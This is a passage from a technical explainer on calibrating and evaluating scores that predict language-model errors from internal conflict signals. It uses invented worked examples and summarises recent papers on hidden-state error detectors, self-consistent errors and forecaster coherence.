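4. Set some topics aside for testing. A random split could put "What is the capital of France?" in the fitting set and "Which city is France's capital?" in the test set, which would reward a score for having learned about France.
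5. Fit a curve from the score to the error rate on the remaining topics.
6. Test the curve, unchanged, on the topics set aside and then on another model.

The usual curve is logistic, with two numbers to fit:

P(error) = σ(a + b × score)

With a = −2.2 and b = 2.25, a score of 0 means a 10 percent chance of error and a score of 0.8 means 40 percent. If b is close to 0, the score barely predicts errors.

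Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose four groups of equal size, in order of score, have error rates of 5, 12, 9 and 30 percent. The drop from 12 to 9 violates this assumption, so the method assigns both groups their average, 10.5 percent. It can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more data than the logistic curve and will fit noise in a small sample.

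The conflict mass is 0 whenever the two readings favour the same answer, so a large share of the questions may score 0. It helps to check the observed error rate of these questions separately, because a logistic curve can misestimate their error rate while fitting the rest well.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and we call a conflict score high above some threshold. All the numbers are invented.

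| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Low score | 90 | 810 | 900 | 10% |
| All answers | 130 | 870 | 1,000 | 13% |

If we flag the 100 answers with high scores as probable errors, 40 of them are actual errors, which is 31 percent of all 130 errors. Flagging 100 answers at random would find about 13 errors, or 10 percent, so the score does about three times as well as chance but still misses 90 errors. Because only 100 answers are flagged, the 40 percent error rate among them is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 30 to 50 percent.

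Now suppose the same model gets easier questions and its overall error rate halves to 6.5 percent. If the score still flags the same share of errors and the same share of correct answers, the results are as follows:

| | Original questions | Half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 answers | 130 | 65 |
| Flagged answers | 100 | 84 |
| Flags that are right | 40% | 24% |
| Errors caught | 31% | 31% |
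| Error rate among the rest | 10% | 5% |

The flag separates errors from correct answers exactly as well as before, but it is now right only 24 percent of the time. A curve that someone fitted on the first set would promise 40 percent. The correction is to shift a in the logistic curve by the change in the log odds of an error:

shift = ln(0.065 / 0.935) − ln(0.13 / 0.87) = −0.77

This adjustment lowers the predicted 40 percent to 24 percent and the predicted 10 percent to 5 percent. It is correct only if the score has the same distribution among errors in both sets, and the same distribution among correct answers in both sets. Easier questions could also produce less conflict, in which case the curve needs refitting on new graded answers.

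### Three metrics for three decisions

AUROC helps in choosing between scores. Here it is the chance that an error scores higher than a correct answer, counting ties as half. In the example it is 0.62 for both sets of questions because it doesn't depend on the overall error rate. It doesn't depend on the scale of the score either, so fitting a logistic curve with a positive b leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the probabilities are accurate.

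A score can also have a high AUROC because it separates hard questions from easy ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) paired correct pieces of reasoning with incorrect ones and found that, on average, 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions. A certainty measure called the logit gap had an AUROC of 0.80 over all pairs, but ranked only 58 percent of the pairs correctly when both pieces answered the same question. The 58 percent figure is the relevant one for choosing the best of several answers to one question. A conflict score should be tested the same way, on several sampled answers per question.

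Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the predicted error rates are from the observed ones. One sorts the answers into groups by predicted error rate, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |predicted error rate − observed error rate|

Here n_g is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. ECE matters when a decision depends on the predicted probability, for example if human review is worthwhile only when the risk of error exceeds 20 percent. Applying the original curve to the easier questions gives an ECE of 0.06, an average gap of 6 percentage points between predicted and observed error rates. Predictions can have a low ECE without distinguishing errors from correct answers. For example, predicting 13 percent for every answer in the original set gives an ECE of 0.

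The risk-coverage curve helps a user choose how many answers to withhold. Coverage is the share of answers the system gives, starting with those with the lowest conflict scores, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, risk is 13 percent at full coverage and 10 percent at 90 percent coverage. If the remaining 900 answers all have the same score, withholding more of them won't help, so a user who can accept only a 5 percent risk can't use this score alone.

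### How well internal signals predict errors

Any internal signal should be compared with simpler ones that need only the model's output. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three such baselines for a probe on medical questions. The first is the average entropy of the tokens in the answer. The second is self-consistency, measured here as the share of three further samples that agree with the original answer. The third is P(True), the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model is asked whether an answer is right.

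Semantic entropy is a stronger baseline but takes more compute. To calculate it, we sample perhaps ten answers from the model, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one group, so if six answers mean Paris and four mean New York, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten answers have the same meaning, it is 0.

Most error detectors that use hidden states are classifiers trained on graded answers. They can use anything that correlates with mistakes, such as an obscure subject, whether or not two readings oppose each other. Their results therefore don't calibrate a conflict score, although they show how much information about errors the hidden states contain.

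Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers of this kind, called random forests, on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They report more than 75 percent accuracy and an AUROC above 0.70. The accuracy is hard to judge without the base rate. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, always predicting the more common outcome would be right 73.5 percent of the time, and the forest that used logit-lens features was right 77.4 percent of the time, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the gain was 16.4 points, from 56.5 to 72.9 percent.

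These forests had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on TriviaQA and between 0.71 and 0.94 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking the models to state their confidence usually worked far worse, but Llama 3 8B's stated confidence in its TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.790 for the forest.

One feature in these forests measures how improbable each layer makes the word the model finally produces, which resembles disagreement between layers. But the forests combine it with other features and learn from errors how to weight them all. The most important features came from the last layer, so they largely reflect output confidence. However, forests that used only the earlier layers did better than forests that used only the last one.

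The detector in *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a small network that takes one layer as input and is trained on graded answers. It doesn't compare readings, although the paper's title mentions "representational inconsistencies". On WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, its AUROC peaked at 0.877 near layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.807 for semantic entropy. Given the answer as well as the question, it beat semantic entropy in all 12 combinations of model and data, by 1 to 18 points.

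Some of that lead may come from selection, because Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, and semantic entropy has no layer to choose. In their more convincing transfer test, which fixed the layer in advance, detectors trained on one data set mostly had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 on another.

Their rejection curve, a risk-coverage curve that plots accuracy instead of risk, is harder to use. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it starts at 85.7 percent accuracy and rises to 91.6 percent after the detector rejects the least confident fifth. The curve has to start at the model's overall accuracy, but their own counts of correct and incorrect answers put that at 56.7 percent. Until this difference is explained, the curve is not a reliable basis for choosing a threshold.

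*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a newer comparison that is more relevant to users. It combined several output signals into one baseline, then added hidden states, again using a classifier trained on errors.

| Task | Gain in AUROC, Qwen | Gain in AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers that may not exist | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

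All four gains were statistically significant, but only Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions was clearly above 0.02. A detector can also succeed on the identifier task for the wrong reason. The task's labels depend on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, and for Qwen the identifier alone, without hidden states, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.98.

In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) combine a measure of disagreement between layers with a classifier trained on errors. They turn each layer's hidden state into a probability distribution over its dimensions and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every pair of layers. For a model with 32 layers, this gives a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. The classifier, a set of small decision trees, converts this map into a chance of error.

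On familiar data, the maps ranked errors slightly worse than a probe on the full hidden state, by 1.4 to 1.8 points on a scale of 100. On new data sets, they ranked errors better, by 1 to 2.9 points, and their probabilities were more accurate. Patterns of layer disagreement may therefore transfer better than raw hidden states. But these results don't calibrate a conflict score, because the dimensions of a hidden state aren't answers and the trees could associate a large divergence with a correct answer. Badash and colleagues leave logistic and isotonic calibration to future work.

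*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests disagreement between outputs, rather than between internal readings, as an error signal. It compares the answer probabilities of an 8-bit copy of a model with those of a lower-precision copy. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.682. Disagreement between the copies added a little to this, and disagreement between two orderings of the answer options added more.

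In the same study, disagreement with a 6-bit second copy rose with the model's own entropy (a rank correlation of 0.41). Disagreement with a 3-bit copy fell as entropy rose (−0.41), because the score then mostly reflected the damage from rounding the weights. A score that compares a good probe with a poor one could similarly reflect mostly the poor probe's errors. The study chose its score on one half of the data and reported results with confidence intervals on the other half, which is a good design to follow for a conflict score.

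The closest evidence for internal readings comes from the layer scores that need no graded answers, which have AUROCs of roughly 0.64 to 0.78. Nobody seems to have completed the whole procedure with a score for opposed internal readings, from freezing the score to testing it on held-out topics and a second model.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may show no conflict. If it learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, every probe, layer and sampled answer may favour Sydney. Such a mistake gets the same conflict score as a well-known fact, so no threshold can separate the two.

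Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Other errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models, and a calibration curve fitted on a small model may not suit a large one.

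They then tested how well common detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
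| Probe trained on errors, same data set | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe trained on errors, other data set | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

Semantic entropy does worst, partly because of how the test works. The test required only the errors in the last column to be consistent, so the correct answers could easily vary more, which is how a sensible measure can fall below 0.5. The probes' scores fell much less, which suggests that hidden states contain some information about these errors. Since the probes learned from graded errors, their scores don't show that the model had opposing readings.

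In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) ran a fairer comparison by keeping only questions that a model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. On three question sets, with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71. Two measures based on the geometry of hidden states did little better, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.76.

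Their own method starts from the idea that a fact learned from many sources has broad support in the weights, while a memorised error has narrow support. It takes the main name in the model's answer and computes the gradient g, which shows how the weights in the last block would have to change to make that name more likely. It then adds a little random noise to the question's input vectors and computes the gradient again, as g′. The score is

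S = |g| × (1 − cos(g, g′))

An answer gets a high score if its gradient is large and changes direction under the noise. The score's AUROC on the consistent answers was between 0.70 and 0.78. This was the best result for every model and question set, but the lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.005 to 0.12. The method needs no graded answers, but it measures how fragile one answer is, not whether two answers compete. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag rare true facts, which a model may have memorised from very few examples.

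A second model can also help find consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and averaged its score with that of the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in every case, to between 0.81 and 0.93 when training and test questions came from the same data set.

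The first model's probe contributed more alongside some second models than others. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight for the smaller model's probe was 0. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found a similar benefit using only the models' outputs. Among answers that a model repeated consistently, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones. Disagreement between two models helps find errors, but it isn't internal conflict and needs its own calibration curve.

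In the worked example, the 90 errors with low scores would include both these consistent errors and guesses, because a good conflict score is also low when the model doesn't know the answer. Output entropy can catch many of the guesses, so a detector that uses both signals should miss fewer errors than one that uses only the conflict score.

### High conflict with a correct answer

In the example, 60 of the 100 high scores belong to correct answers. Some of these scores may come from a faulty probe. Others may reflect real conflicts that the model resolved correctly, as when it answers "Paris" after a prompt has named New York as the capital of France. The results for Belief Dominance suggest that this happens often.

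*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning that models were working from, and compared their final answers with those they gave after clean reasoning. Probes detected the inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, at least 0.30 higher than the best output signal. But the same probes performed at or near chance when predicting which errors would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

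A conflict score could likewise rise for every planted contradiction, and so measure conflict very well, but still have an AUROC near 0.5 for errors among those questions. A flat calibration curve therefore means that the score shouldn't be used to warn of errors on that kind of question, though it may still be a valid measure of conflict. Prompts with false claims should have a separate curve, because a given amount of conflict may lead to errors more often there than on plain questions.

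These correct answers also limit what a system can safely do with a flag. Suppose each question in the example has two possible answers, and the system switches to the other answer whenever the score is high. It would correct 40 errors but make 60 correct answers wrong, lowering accuracy from 87 to 85 percent. Sending the 100 flagged answers to a human or a stronger model is a better use of the score.

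### Does incoherence predict bad forecasts?

Forecasting research, where the truth becomes known later, uses scores closely related to those that compare a statement with its negation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini for the probabilities of linked events. They used ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and conditional probability. The checks use only the models' outputs, so the study measures incoherence in their answers, not in their hidden states.

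They measured incoherence as arbitrage, the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation give an arbitrage score of about 0.01, the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but they give about 0.06 because the score weights errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. By this standard, o1-mini violated the negation rule on 58 percent of the pairs from forecasting websites.

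The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The table shows the correlation between arbitrage and the Brier score. A positive value means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
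| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check predicted accuracy well on both question sets, but on the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check tended to be more accurate. A forecaster can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50 percent to every question. A score based on negation alone is therefore a doubtful guide to accuracy, at least when it is computed from a model's outputs.

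These correlations compare one forecaster with another, which limits their use for calibration. They could arise because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Calibrating a conflict score requires evidence that a single model makes more mistakes on the questions where it is less coherent.

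They also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the coherent ones that an arbitrageur would bet on. This made the model more coherent on the checks they corrected, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy. This result is consistent with the theorem that Hess and Levine cite, because the theorem is about the total error of the whole set, while a user usually cares about one forecast in it. In the earlier example, where 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.65 and 0.35, the total error falls, but if the event occurs, the squared error of the forecast for the event itself rises from 0.04 to 0.12.

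### What a report should state

A calibrated conflict score means little without five pieces of information:

- **Data:** the model and its version, the number and source of the questions, how the answers were graded, and which topics were in the fitting and test sets. It should also be clear whether the score measures disagreement directly or comes from a classifier trained on errors.
- **Base rate:** the error rate in both sets, with the number of errors. "Right 40 percent of the time" is impressive if 13 percent of the answers are wrong and useless if 40 percent are.
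- **Baselines:** the results of output entropy, P(True) and semantic entropy on the same questions, with their cost in extra runs of the model.
- **Gain over output confidence:** the difference in AUROC between a curve that uses only output signals and one that adds the conflict score, such as P(error) = σ(a + b × conflict + c × entropy), with a confidence interval. Both curves need fitting on the same questions and testing on the same held-out topics.
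- **Transfer:** AUROC, ECE and the risk-coverage curve on held-out topics and on another model, before any refitting. If only the ECE gets worse, a new base rate may be the cause, and a small graded sample may be enough to correct the curve. If the AUROC falls towards 0.5, the score doesn't predict errors there, and refitting the curve won't help.
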